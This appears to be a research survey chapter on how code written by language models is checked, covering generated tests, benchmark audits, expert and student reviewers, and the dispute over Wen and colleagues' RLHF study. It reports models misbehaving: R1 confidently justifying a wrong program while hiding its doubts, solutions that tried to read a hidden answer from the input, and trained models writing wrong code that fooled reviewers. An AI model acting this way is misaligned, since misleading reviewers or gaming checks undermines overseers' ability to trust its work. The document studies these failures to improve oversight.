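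A language model can write a short program, called a generator, to produce inputs too large for it to type out, such as a network with a million points. Wang and colleagues next ask their model to think of mistakes contestants might make, then to write a generator and about 20 commands that use it to produce inputs of different sizes and kinds. The validator checks each input, and the model uses any error messages to try again. A known correct solution then supplies the expected outputs.

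Zhou and colleagues divide the generator's work into three strategies, each of which would catch a different kind of faulty program:

- **Every small input.** For the coin problem, trying all amounts from 1 to 20 exposes the greedy program at 6. Many bugs show up on small inputs if a tester tries all of them, and random large inputs may miss them.
- **Random and extreme values.** The largest permitted numbers can overflow the space a program sets aside for them. This group also includes inputs that defeat popular shortcuts.
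- **Worst cases for running time.** In the coin problem the largest amount is enough. In the problem about cows described earlier, the slow program needed 200,000 identical cows, which a random generator would almost never produce.

The strategies overlap a good deal. On 720 problems, leaving out any one of them raised the false acceptance rate from 1.3% to at most 1.7%.

Testing a program also requires a checker, which decides whether each output is valid. The checker can't rely on a list of acceptable outputs, because a problem that asks for an ordering of n points may have as many as n! valid answers. Zhou and colleagues choose among three candidate checkers by testing them on 40 cases, each with an output that looks reasonable but may contain a mistake.

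They also cover interactive problems, in which a program sends queries to the judge and receives answers, as in a number-guessing game. The judge is then also a program, and if it is poorly written, it may accept incorrect solutions. To pick a good one, they make faulty copies of a correct solution by introducing small errors, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". They keep the judge program that accepts the original and rejects the largest number of faulty copies.

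### More tests, or tests aimed at one program

Adding tests is the obvious way to catch more wrong programs. In *OJBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 232 problems from China's National Olympiad in Informatics and the ICPC, with the organisers' own tests, about 32 per problem. As they judged the models' programs on more of these tests, every model's score fell, even for strong models of the time such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

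Adding tests can only lower a score or leave it unchanged, because a program counts as correct only if it passes every test. A lower score still shows that the smaller set accepted incorrect programs, provided the added tests are sound. OJBench checked its added tests by running contestants' correct programs on them, and it left out problems that need a special checker.

*TestCase-Eval*, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues in which contestants looked for counterexamples, shows how quickly the gains shrink. It has 500 Codeforces problems from 2024, with 200 incorrect submissions for each. In one task, models and people saw only the problem statement and wrote tests to catch as many of the 200 submissions as possible.

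| Number of tests | Faulty programs caught by Qwen3-32B | By human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 56.2% |
| 5 | 82.3% | 85.7% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 93.5% |
| 20 | 95.7% | 97.2% |

Qwen3-32B was the best of the 19 models, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4.1 reached only 80.0% with 20 tests. Going from one test to five caught another 31.5% of the faulty programs, and going from 10 to 20 caught another 3.1%. The remaining programs tend to have bugs that appear on very few inputs, so somebody has to read the code and work out which inputs would break it.

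In the other task, the models and experts saw a faulty program and had one attempt to expose it. The experts succeeded 93.3% of the time, as reported earlier, compared with 56.2% for a single test written without seeing any program. Qwen3-32B succeeded 43.8% of the time, less often than with a single test written without seeing a program. The two tasks used different samples of programs, so the comparison is rough, but reading the code clearly helped the experts and did not visibly help the model. Qwen3-32B did worst on slow programs, exposing 21.2% of them, compared with 52.2% of those that gave a wrong answer.

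Shi and colleagues gave newer models more help with the same job. They started from roughly 6,000 programs that Codeforces had rejected but the tests in *CodeContests+* had accepted. Their agent reads one of these programs and suggests how it might fail. It can run the program on small inputs to check a suspicion, or calculate how many steps a loop would take in the worst case. It then writes a generator for a full-size input meant to make the program fail. The input counts as a hack only if the validator accepts it, a trusted solution handles it, and the target program fails on it.

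The agent broke 64.83% of the programs when it used DeepSeek V3.2, but only 23.76% when Shi and colleagues switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. With GPT-5-Mini, it broke 51.40%. That rate fell to 46.60% when the agent couldn't revise failed attacks, and by only about 1.5 percentage points when it lacked the component that analyses the code. Much of the agent's success therefore seems to come from reasoning and repeated attempts, and little from the separate analysis step.

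Some programs compare long strings by reducing each to a short number, called a hash, and treating strings with equal hashes as identical. Two different strings can share a hash, but a random test is very unlikely to contain such a pair. One part of the agent uses the program's hash formula to calculate such a pair. Only about 0.4% of the submissions were open to this attack, and it made all of them fail.

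### Error rates of the improved tests

Two studies, one by Zhou and colleagues and one by Shi and colleagues, compared several test sets, using official verdicts on human submissions as the standard. Zhou and colleagues used 7,538 problems, each with 13 correct and 13 incorrect programs. Shi and colleagues used 2,000 problems, and the figures below are for the 1,000 with a single valid output. TACO and HardTests are two other collections of contest problems with automatically generated tests.

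| Test set | False acceptance (Zhou) | False rejection (Zhou) | False acceptance (Shi) | False rejection (Shi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 23.7% | 1.0% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% | 20.8% | 1.7% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 16.3% | 3.5% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% | 14.3% | 4.0% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% | – | – |
| CodeContests+ with CodeHacker's tests | – | – | 3.7% | 4.1% |

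The two studies report very different results for the CodeContests tests. In one, the tests reject nearly half of all correct programs and accept few incorrect ones. In the other, they accept almost every correct program and about a quarter of the incorrect ones.

A large part of the difference probably comes from illegal inputs, which Shi and colleagues removed from every test set before measuring anything. Removing them lets through correct programs that had been wrongly rejected, but also many incorrect programs that had failed only because a faulty test rejected nearly everything. Shi and colleagues saw the same thing on a small scale when they applied stricter validators to *CodeContests+* and the share of incorrect programs it rejected fell from 82.18% to 82.08%. They call this a masking effect. It suggests that the low false acceptance rate for CodeContests in the first column makes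 its tests look better than they are.

Illegal inputs can't explain the gap for *CodeContests+*, because 99.66% of its tests passed Shi and colleagues' validators. The cause is unclear, but part of the gap could come from the compiler set-up, which Shi and colleagues copied from Codeforces, or from the table's omission of problems that need a checker. Until someone runs both test sets under the same conditions, the false rejection rates in particular deserve caution.

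AutoCode did much better on the smaller set of 720 recent Codeforces problems, with a false acceptance rate of 1.3% and a false rejection rate of 1.2%. GPT-5 wrote the tests for this set, whereas o3 wrote them for the larger one. Language models also wrote the programs being tested. Either change could have made the task easier, so the 1.3% rate may not hold for programs written by people.

CodeHacker's added tests cut the false acceptance rate of *CodeContests+* from 14.3% to 3.7%, but its agent had aimed those tests at programs from the same collection. A test built to break one program will often break others with the same bug, but the improvement is likely to be smaller on new programs.

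The effect on models' scores is a better guide, since the agent did not design its tests around their programs. With the added tests, DeepSeek V3.2's success rate fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and that of Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off fell from 51.0% to 47.5%. This means that about 2% of the programs previously accepted from the stronger model were wrong, compared with nearly 7% of those from the weaker one. A weaker model submits more incorrect programs, so more of them pass the original tests. Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5-Mini swapped places in the ranking, but their scores were never more than 0.2 percentage points apart, which is too close to support Shi and colleagues' interpretation that GPT-5-Mini is more robust.

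The number of tests matters less than their quality. Wang and colleagues counted the problems on which a test set correctly judged at least 90% of the correct programs and at least 90% of the incorrect ones. *CodeContests+* had over 80% more such problems than CodeContests with a quarter as many tests, and almost twice as many such problems with about the same number of tests.

Developers often reward a model during training for each program that passes, so bad tests can also reinforce wrong programs and discourage correct ones. Wang and colleagues trained versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from each dataset. As expected, the version trained on the best-tested part of *CodeContests+* did modestly better on LiveCodeBench than the version trained on CodeContests, solving 81.2% of the medium problems compared with 78.6%, and 34.0% of the hard ones compared with 32.9%.

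### Tests for changes to real software

A contest problem comes with a statement precise enough to settle a dispute about a test, which software projects rarely have. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug or a missing feature, along with the code from before a human developer fixed it, and has to change the code.

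Two groups of hidden tests then check the result. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second group check that everything that worked before still works. Nobody has written down which inputs are legal or which behaviours are acceptable, so there is no basis for a complete validator or checker.

Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, had tests that could pass the same code on one run and fail it on another. Occasionally they failed the benchmark's own reference solution. In two cases the code handled Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference solution sorted the items and always passed, while some of the models' solutions left them unsorted and passed only when the items happened to come out in the right order.

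OpenAI tried to clean up SWE-bench in 2024. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the original tests sometimes required details that the task never mentioned, and that some descriptions had several reasonable readings, of which the tests accepted only one. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified.

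OpenAI's 2026 audit found many faulty tests that the review had missed. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on each problem and selected 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each of these, and they found that at least 82 (59.4%) had tests that reject working solutions.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems have faulty tests, since the audit found 82. The audit could also miss tests that were too weak, the reverse of AlphaCode's blind spot. If a problem's tests were so weak that almost any change passed, o3 would have passed them every time, and the problem would not have been among the 138.

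OpenAI also found that every leading model it tried could reproduce some of the original human fixes, presumably because those fixes were in the models' training data. This makes overly strict tests more harmful, because a model that has memorized the original fix will match its incidental details and pass, while a model that produces a different but equally good fix may fail.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks and concluded that about 30% had faults bad enough to misrepresent what a model can do. These faults again included overly strict tests.

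Those faults bear on the finding by Kaddour and colleagues, described in the previous section, that coding agents are badly overconfident, because the study's 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro. Suppose 30 of the tasks were faulty and, in the most generous case for the agents, the tests had rejected a correct patch on all 30. GPT-5.2-Codex would then have solved 65% of the tasks instead of 35%, against an average confidence of 73%. Gemini 3 Pro would have solved 52%, still far below its average confidence of 77%. Claude Opus 4.5 would have solved 57%, close to its average confidence of 61%. This case is very unlikely, because the agents surely wrote incorrect patches for some of the faulty tasks. But the true gap between confidence and success may be noticeably smaller than the published one, especially for Claude.

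## Olympiad medallists reading failed solutions

A judge's verdict shows that a program failed, and sometimes on which test, but somebody has to read the code to find out why. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had medallists from international programming contests read 125 failed programs by a language model and 125 by human contestants with a similar rating. The medallists read each program line by line and recorded why it failed.

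### The problems and the readers

The benchmark had 584 problems when it appeared in June 2025. They came from Codeforces, the ICPC, the International Olympiad in Informatics and its national selection contests, and a few university contests. The team collected each problem while its contest was still running, before anyone had published a solution that a model could have memorized or looked up.

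Zheng and colleagues took their verdicts from established online judges, which avoids many of the faults of home-made tests. Before a Codeforces contest, expert testers try to get faulty programs past the tests, and afterwards Codeforces adds every successful hack to the final test set.

Codeforces lets anyone who has solved a problem label it with the techniques it needs, and some of these labels are careless or deliberately wrong. The medallists relabelled the problems, and at least one other expert checked each set of labels. They also recorded what makes each problem hard. Some problems mainly require knowing a standard technique, and some require a long derivation. Others, which they call observation-heavy, depend on noticing something. For example, the solution to one game about colouring cells fits in twenty lines once the solver notices that a table of values repeats every 34 entries.

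Difficulty follows the Codeforces rating scale, on which a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem that matches their own rating. A contestant rated r solves a problem rated d with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)), so they solve a problem rated 400 points below them about 91% of the time. Problems rated up to 2000 count as easy, those above 2000 and up to 3000 as medium, and the rest as hard.

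A model can solve a smaller share of one kind of problem yet have a higher rating on it, because ratings adjust for difficulty. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems that need two markers moving along a list, and only 37% of those that need a segment tree, a structure for answering questions about ranges of a list. The segment tree problems were far harder, and after adjusting for that, the model's rating was 2495 on them and 1923 on the two-marker problems. Most models did worst on observation-heavy problems, such as game theory and greedy problems, where their ratings were below 1500.

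With one attempt per problem and no tools, o4-mini-high did best, solving 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones. No model solved a hard one. GPT-5.2 later solved 5 of the 15 hard problems in the benchmark's set for the third quarter of 2025, but with so few problems, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The failed programs that the medallists read came from o3-mini, which is older than both of these models, so current models may make a different mix of errors.

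### Wrong ideas and wrong code

For each failed program, the medallists noted the verdict, whether the program failed the sample cases in the problem statement, and whether the fault lay in the idea or the implementation. Using the greedy method for coins of 1, 3 and 4 is an error in the idea, because the method fails even when coded correctly. Stopping a loop one step early in an otherwise sound method is an error in the implementation.

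| Type of failure | o3-mini compared with human contestants (125 programs each) |
|---|---|
| Faulty logic in the algorithm | 34 more |
| Faulty logic in the implementation | 25 fewer |
| Wrong result on the sample cases | 45 more |

o3-mini also made more false observations about the problems, but its programs almost never crashed. All the errors in setting initial values and in input or output format came from people.

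A difference of 45 means that at least 45 of o3-mini's 125 failed programs, or 36%, gave a wrong result on a case printed in the problem statement. Running the samples would have caught these errors. Human contestants could do that before submitting but o3-mini could not, so the gap partly reflects a lack of tools. The model's record on implementation is more impressive for the same reason, since it made fewer coding mistakes than the contestants even though it couldn't run its programs.

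The surplus of wrong ideas is harder to interpret. A contestant who has no promising idea usually submits nothing, but the prompt told each model to implement a solution for every problem. The human sample probably leaves out many problems on which the contestant's thinking was just as poor. Zheng and colleagues also don't report how often two medallists reading the same program agreed on why it failed.

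The medallists also found behaviour that the verdicts did not show. Many of o3-mini's failures on interactive problems had the verdict "idleness limit exceeded", which usually means that the program and the judge's program stopped exchanging messages. The medallists examined solutions to one such problem by o3-mini-high, the same model with more reasoning effort. The program had to work out a hidden formula by asking the judge up to 500 questions. One solution instead tried to read the formula from the input, assuming that the judge supplies it there in a special mode for hacks. Another asked a single question in the smallest case and otherwise printed a fixed guess.

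Both solutions came with fairly frank explanations. The model described the second as "almost certainly wrong on many hidden expressions", so a model doesn't always claim that its failed program works.

### A confident explanation of a wrong program

Zheng and colleagues report that models often confidently justified wrong solutions. They don't give a count, but they print one case at length, DeepSeek R1's attempt at a Codeforces problem rated 1600, which puts it in the easy group.

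The problem gives a list of numbers. A move takes any number, adds 1 to it, and puts it at the end of the list. The goal is to use any number of moves to get the list that comes first in dictionary order, which means making the first number as small as possible, then the second, and so on.

R1's program moves every number that has a smaller one somewhere to its right. It leaves the others in place and adds the moved numbers at the end in increasing order. This works on the sample case 2, 1, 3. The program moves the 2, which becomes a 3, and prints 1, 3, 3. Changing the last number to 4 is enough to break it:

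| Input | R1's program | Best possible list |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 3 |
| 2, 1, 4 | 1, 4, 3 | 1, 3, 5 |
| 5, 2, 1, 4 | 1, 4, 3, 6 | 1, 3, 5, 6 |

In the second row, no number to the right of the 4 is smaller, so the program leaves the 4 in place. But it has already moved the 2 to the end, where it became a 3, and moving the 4 as well would put that 3 ahead of it. A correct program keeps numbers in place only until a moved number is smaller than the next one it would keep, and then moves all the rest.

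R1 ended its answer by claiming that the code passed all the samples and that it worked because the moved numbers end up in sorted order. Sorting is the best way to arrange those numbers, but the program's mistake is in choosing which numbers to move. R1's explanation leaves out that harder step, so a reader who checked only what R1 had written could easily approve the program.

R1's reasoning before the answer showed much more doubt, none of which appeared in the final explanation. R1 returned several times to versions of the same idea, then wrote that it was short of time and would write some code and "hope it works".

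o4-mini-high solved the same problem with access to a terminal, and on the way it tried exactly the same rule. It compared the rule with an exhaustive search, first on a few lists of three numbers between 1 and 3, and found no difference. Such lists can't expose the fault. A number moves only if a smaller one follows it, so it starts at 2 or more and becomes at least 3, and no number left in place can be larger than that. The model then tried random lists of four numbers between 1 and 5, and the rule soon failed on 5, 2, 1, 4. A revised rule failed on 4, 1, 1, 5, and the next revision led to a correct solution.

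Both models had the same wrong rule, but o4-mini-high could run code, and it found a counterexample by comparing the rule with an exhaustive search. That gave it a reason to abandon the rule, and R1 never had such a reason. The models also differ in other ways, so a single problem can't show how much the terminal helped.

The medallists found that the solution lacked a condition for when to stop leaving numbers in place, whereas a judge would have reported only a wrong answer. A supervisor who knows about the missing condition can construct more counterexamples, see that the method is close to a correct one, and look for the same gap in other solutions.

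The medallists knew that every program they read had failed, and a reader who knows that a bug exists can keep looking until one turns up. If R1's program had been mixed with correct ones, some of the medallists might have accepted it. The study therefore gives no false acceptance rate for expert readers. It also gives no false rejection rate, because the medallists read no correct programs in this exercise.

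### Grading the plan apart from the code

The medallists had to infer the idea from the finished program. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) asked models to write the idea down first as an editorial, the explanation of a solution that organisers publish after a contest. They then had each model write a program that followed its own editorial, and they used the official tests to judge the program.

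The full study covered 83 problems and 19 models. An Olympiad medallist who had also competed in the ICPC World Finals graded 22 of the editorials, which GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 had written for the 11 problems of a 2025 university contest. The grader didn't know which model had written which editorial. An editorial counted as correct only if its method would give right answers within the time and memory limits.

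| Expert's grade for the plan | Program passed | Program failed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 3 |
| Incorrect | 0 | 7 |

A supervisor who accepted every program whose plan the expert approved would have accepted all 12 working programs and 3 of the 10 that failed, a false acceptance rate of 30%. The precision of acceptance would have been 80%, compared with a base rate of 55%. These figures are rough. Even with no false rejections among 12 programs, the true rate of false rejection could be as high as about 22%. The expert was grading only the plans, and the three accepted programs that failed had sound ones, so approving them was not a mistake. Two of the three were too slow and one crashed. One of the slow ones converted a number to text every time it made a check.

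Five of the seven incorrect plans used a wrong algorithm, and two used a method that was too slow. Both models went wrong on a problem in which computing students and arts students sit in a row of seats divided into pairs, and every computing student must end up paired with an arts student. Students can move only into an empty seat next to their own, so their order never changes. The full row CCAA, where C is a computing student and A an arts student, therefore has no solution, although everyone could be paired if students could sit anywhere. R1's plan let students move anywhere. GPT-5's plan kept them in order but paired them greedily from the left, which can use up too many seats. According to the official editorial, many human teams also rushed into a wrong greedy solution.

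The instructions for writing an editorial required each model to explain why its solution was correct and how it handled every case. Models therefore had to give a justification even when they had not found a sound method, so the presence of one is no evidence that the program works.

Hadhoud and colleagues also gave the models official editorials to follow, to see how much a correct plan would help:

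| Model | No editorial | Own editorial | Official editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| o3 | 51.8% | 45.8% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Average of all 19 | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

Even GPT-5 failed on 14 of the 83 problems when it had a correct method. Hadhoud and colleagues conclude that implementation remains a serious weakness, while Zheng and colleagues call it a strength of the model they tested. The findings are partly compatible, because Zheng and colleagues compared one strong model with people, whereas Hadhoud and colleagues' average includes many weak models.

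The studies also separate idea from implementation at different points. Official editorials are short and assume that the reader knows the standard techniques, so a model may still have to work out details that the medallists would have counted as part of the idea. R1 did slightly better with its own editorials than with the official ones, and the expert found one of R1's explanations easier to follow than the official version. When a model fails with an official editorial, the cause may therefore be a gap in the explanation as well as bad coding.

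Grading one editorial in this much detail can take an expert several hours, so Hadhoud and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could do it. They gave it the problem, the official editorial and the model-written editorial, and had it answer the same questions as the expert.

| Question | Editorials | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Is the plan correct? | 22 | 81.8% |
| If correct, does it match the official method? | 15 | 73.3% |
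| If incorrect, why? | 7 | 71.4% |
| If incorrect, how serious is the error? | 7 | 42.9% |

On the first question, Cohen's kappa was 0.61. Kappa measures agreement beyond what two graders would reach by chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Together with the 81.8% agreement, this kappa implies that the model judge approved 13 plans to the expert's 15, rejecting 3 that the expert considered correct and accepting 1 of the 7 that the expert considered incorrect. If the expert was always right, the judge's false rejection rate was 20% and its false acceptance rate 14%, though a single different answer would change the second figure a lot.

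Raw agreement can be high when nearly all the answers are the same. The judge and the expert agreed on whether an editorial got a crucial detail of the problem wrong in 20 of 22 cases (90.9%), but kappa was slightly below zero because each flagged only one editorial, and not the same one.

There was only one expert, so nobody knows how often two experts would agree, and 81.8% agreement may be close to what they would reach. The expert and the judge also had the official solution for comparison. A supervisor checking a program for a new problem doesn't, and would probably find it harder to tell a correct but unfamiliar method from a wrong one.

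## Student reviewers with ten minutes per program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave student programmers a mix of correct and incorrect programs to review, whereas the medallists had read only failed ones. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. They accepted 29.6% of the incorrect programs a model wrote before extra training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterwards.

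The extra training imitated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Because human ratings are expensive, developers usually train a second model to predict them and use its predictions as the reward. Wen and colleagues suspected that a model trained this way might get better at convincing reviewers without getting better at the task.

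### The reviewers and their pay

The problems came from APPS, one of the datasets that AlphaCode's developers had inspected. Each problem has 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them. For each of 250 problems, the students reviewed one program that the model wrote before the extra training and one that it wrote after. No student saw the same problem twice, and none knew which version of the model had written a program.

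Wen and colleagues hired twenty reviewers, tried each out on ten programs, and kept ten of the reviewers. They dropped people who cheated, for instance by handing in reviews that read like ChatGPT's, and people who were very careless. Some of the careless ones had typed test inputs in the wrong format and then blamed the program. The ten who stayed were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience, and a few had tried competitive programming. An unscreened group would probably have made more mistakes.

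The students worked on a web page that showed the problem and the code and ran the program on any input they typed. The page blocked copying to keep them from pasting the code into ChatGPT, so the results describe reviewers working without a model's help.

Each review ended with one of five answers, from certain that the code was wrong to certain that it was correct. Wen and colleagues counted an answer as acceptance only if the student leaned towards "correct", so "unsure" counted as rejection. The pay depended on the answer:

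| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

The scheme rewards accurate verdicts but not honest reports of confidence. A student with no idea whether a program works earns $5 on average by claiming to be certain, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by admitting to being unsure. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidences as probabilities. Students still have reason to choose honestly between "correct" and "wrong", because they always earn more on average by picking the verdict that seems more likely.

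### Training on the two easiest tests

Wen and colleagues had no large collection of human ratings of programs, so they designed a substitute reward based on how people review. In a pilot study, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the model's early programs had passed most often.

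Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model. They first trained it to imitate the reference solutions in APPS, which produced the "before" version. They then trained it on 2,165 problems with the substitute reward, which produced the "after" version.

A reward like this can't distinguish a correct program from a merely plausible one. If the two simplest tests for the coin problem were the amounts 1 and 5, the greedy program would get the same reward as a correct one.

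The students' verdicts had a similar weakness. They correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest tests (0.59) than with whether it passed all the tests (0.49). The first correlation was almost as high as the one between different students' verdicts (0.63).

### Error rates before and after the training

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
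| Wrong verdicts on all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per review | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

After the training, the share of programs the students accepted rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of all programs that were correct barely rose. The share of wrong verdicts rose by 14.4 points, so nearly all the extra programs they accepted must have been incorrect.

Less effort doesn't explain the rise, because the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Both average times are close to the ten-minute limit, so many students probably ran out of time, and a longer limit might have lowered the error rates. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit or compare reviewers of different ability.

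Nine of the ten students made more errors on the later programs. A paired test across the ten gave p = 0.049, so a difference at least this large would occur about one time in twenty if the training had no effect. That is fairly weak evidence by itself. The false acceptance rates also come from only about 100 problems, those that both versions of the model failed, so each rate could easily be off by nine or ten percentage points.

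The published rates don't include false rejections, but a rough estimate is possible. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ran the "before" version themselves and found that about 35% of its programs were correct. If that share stayed the same and the 29.6% held for all the incorrect programs, then 100 programs would have divided roughly like this:

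| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 23 | 23 |
| Correct, rejected | 12 | 12 |
| Incorrect, accepted | 19 | 34 |
| Incorrect, rejected | 46 | 31 |

On this estimate, the students rejected about a third of the correct programs. Of the programs they accepted, just over half were correct before the training and about 40% after it, hardly better than the base rate of 35%. A reviewer who rejected every program without reading it would have been wrong about 35% of the time. The students were wrong slightly less often than that before the training and clearly more often after it.

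The reference verdicts also contain errors, because they depend on the APPS tests, which AlphaCode's developers had found to accept many wrong programs. A wrong program that passed the tests counted as correct, so a student who spotted its bug was recorded as making a false rejection. This probably explains some of the 12 false rejections in the table.

The false acceptance rate is more reliable, since every program it counts failed at least one test. It would be too high only if some tests reject correct programs. Both versions of the model were tested on the same problems with the same tests, so faulty tests probably distort the rate itself more than its increase between versions.

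### Why the wrong programs were convincing

Before the training, an incorrect program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards incorrect programs could pass all of a student's three to five tests. Wen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two programs for the same problem. The input is a list of 1s and −1s, followed by a series of queries. Each query specifies a stretch of the list, and the program must print 1 if the whole list can be rearranged so that this stretch adds up to zero, and 0 otherwise.

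The answer depends only on whether the stretch has an even length and whether the list contains enough of each number to fill half the stretch. Neither program checks these conditions. The earlier one sorts the list and then adds the first and last numbers of the stretch, in a separate, clearly named function. The later one has no separate functions. It sorts the queries, keeps a running total in a loop, and answers queries inside a second loop.

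| List | Stretch | Right answer | Program before training | Program after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 1st to 2nd | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1, 1, 1 | 1st to 3rd | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1st to 2nd | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The later program gets the last row right by accident. It adds the first three numbers instead of the first two, subtracts the first, and gets zero.

It also mixes up counting positions from 0 with counting from 1, so it prints 0 for every stretch that reaches the end of the list. The two-number list in the first row of the table is enough to expose this error. The student's tests evidently didn't include such a case, because the program passed all of them. Although it fooled its reviewer, the program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests for the problem, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program, which the students found easy to reject.

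The separate function made the earlier program's mistake easy to find by reading. With the later program, the students gave up on following the logic and relied on tests, and the training had prepared the model to write programs that pass that kind of check. Wen and colleagues found the same tendency across the incorrect programs, which had fewer separate functions and more possible paths through the code after the training.

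The later programs also contained fewer of the faults that reviewers look for first. Many students began by scanning for code that might crash in unusual cases. In one problem, a cinema clerk sells 25-rouble tickets to a queue of people holding notes of 25, 50 or 100 roubles, and the program must decide whether the clerk can always give change. Students rejected the earlier program because it looked at the two people before the current one, even when the current person was first in the queue. The later program was also wrong, but it didn't have this fault and passed all five tests that a student wrote.

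In Python, a negative index counts back from the end of a list, so the suspicious line would make the program look at the last people in the queue rather than crash by reading outside the list, as Wen and colleagues say it would. The students were right to distrust the line, but any who rejected the program because they expected a crash were mistaken about what was wrong with it.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the reviewers' tests. A simpler explanation is that the reward favoured programs that pass easy tests, and the students then tried more easy tests. This explanation doesn't require the model to have learned anything about people. Passing an easy test was decent evidence that a program was correct before the training, but much weaker evidence once the training had selected programs for passing easy tests.

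### The dispute over the training

Wen and colleagues present their training as a standard form of RLHF, and their paper's title makes a claim about RLHF in general. Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the work but found problems when they examined its code.

The code cut off every programming problem after 384 tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that language models read and write. This removed the end of about 35% of the problems by one of the critics' counts and about 30% by another. The end of a contest problem often gives the output format and the sample cases. The code also limited each program to 384 tokens, which is a few dozen lines of Python.

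Chandna and colleagues argue that the length limit may have encouraged dense code, since a program that breaks off halfway earns nothing. This could explain part of the loss of readability. A model that can't see the whole problem might also write more complicated code to cover conditions it has to guess. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programming.

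They have stronger evidence against the other half of the study, in which a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The code cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model didn't have enough information to find the answer. The reward model, which scored the arguments, was never given the story. The model could therefore learn to argue convincingly but could hardly learn to choose the right answer.

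The critics repeated the training with the full stories, a newer base model, and instructions to reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy still did not appear. The original result on stories therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up that have little to do with human feedback.

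They reran only this experiment. Each run took eight large processors about three days, and their academic budget was small. They didn't retrain the programming model, and they didn't ask anyone to review its programs or the arguments about stories.

Wen and colleagues replied in a forum version of the critique, posted in December 2025. They say the flaws in the reward were deliberate, because real supervision is flawed too. In the programming experiment, they meant to imitate a reviewer's lack of time to write tests. They point out that they never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for deception. They also say that cutting off long texts is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to avoid it, although the leading laboratories probably can.

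The reply is reasonable about the two easy tests, which the paper describes openly. It is less convincing about the shortened texts, which the paper doesn't mention. A reader who sees the word "standard" would assume that the model was given the full text of each problem.

One result in the original paper suggests that the shortened texts weren't the main cause in programming. Wen and colleagues trained another version of the model with a reward for passing all the tests instead of the two simplest, and the students reviewed its programs for 160 of the problems. This version did solve more problems than the starting model, and the false acceptance rate rose much less. Wen and colleagues mention no other change, so the same length limits probably applied. If so, the limits alone can't explain the larger rise with the weak reward.

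The weak reward also may not resemble ordinary RLHF. No human ratings were used to train the programming model, and two easy tests are a crude substitute for them. The set-up looks more like rewarding a model for passing tests as poor as those described earlier. The programming experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can produce wrong programs that get past reviewers, but much weaker evidence about training on real human ratings. Chandna and colleagues don't deny that such training can encourage models to mislead people, but they think the reported effects are probably much too large.

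The dispute doesn't affect the measurements of the students. Ten screened and paid students with ten minutes per program accepted about 30% of the wrong programs in one set and 48% in the other, however the programs came about. The 30% doesn't depend on the disputed training, because the model wrote those programs before it. The 48% applies to programs selected for passing easy tests, and a supervisor today may well be reviewing similar programs, since coding agents often run a few tests before they submit.

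Nobody appears to have repeated the programming study with a current model. The model in the study solved only about a third of the problems, and a stronger model would solve many of the ones it failed. The stronger model's remaining mistakes would tend to be on harder problems, where a student has more to understand in the same ten minutes.

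## Reviewers helped by a model that criticises code

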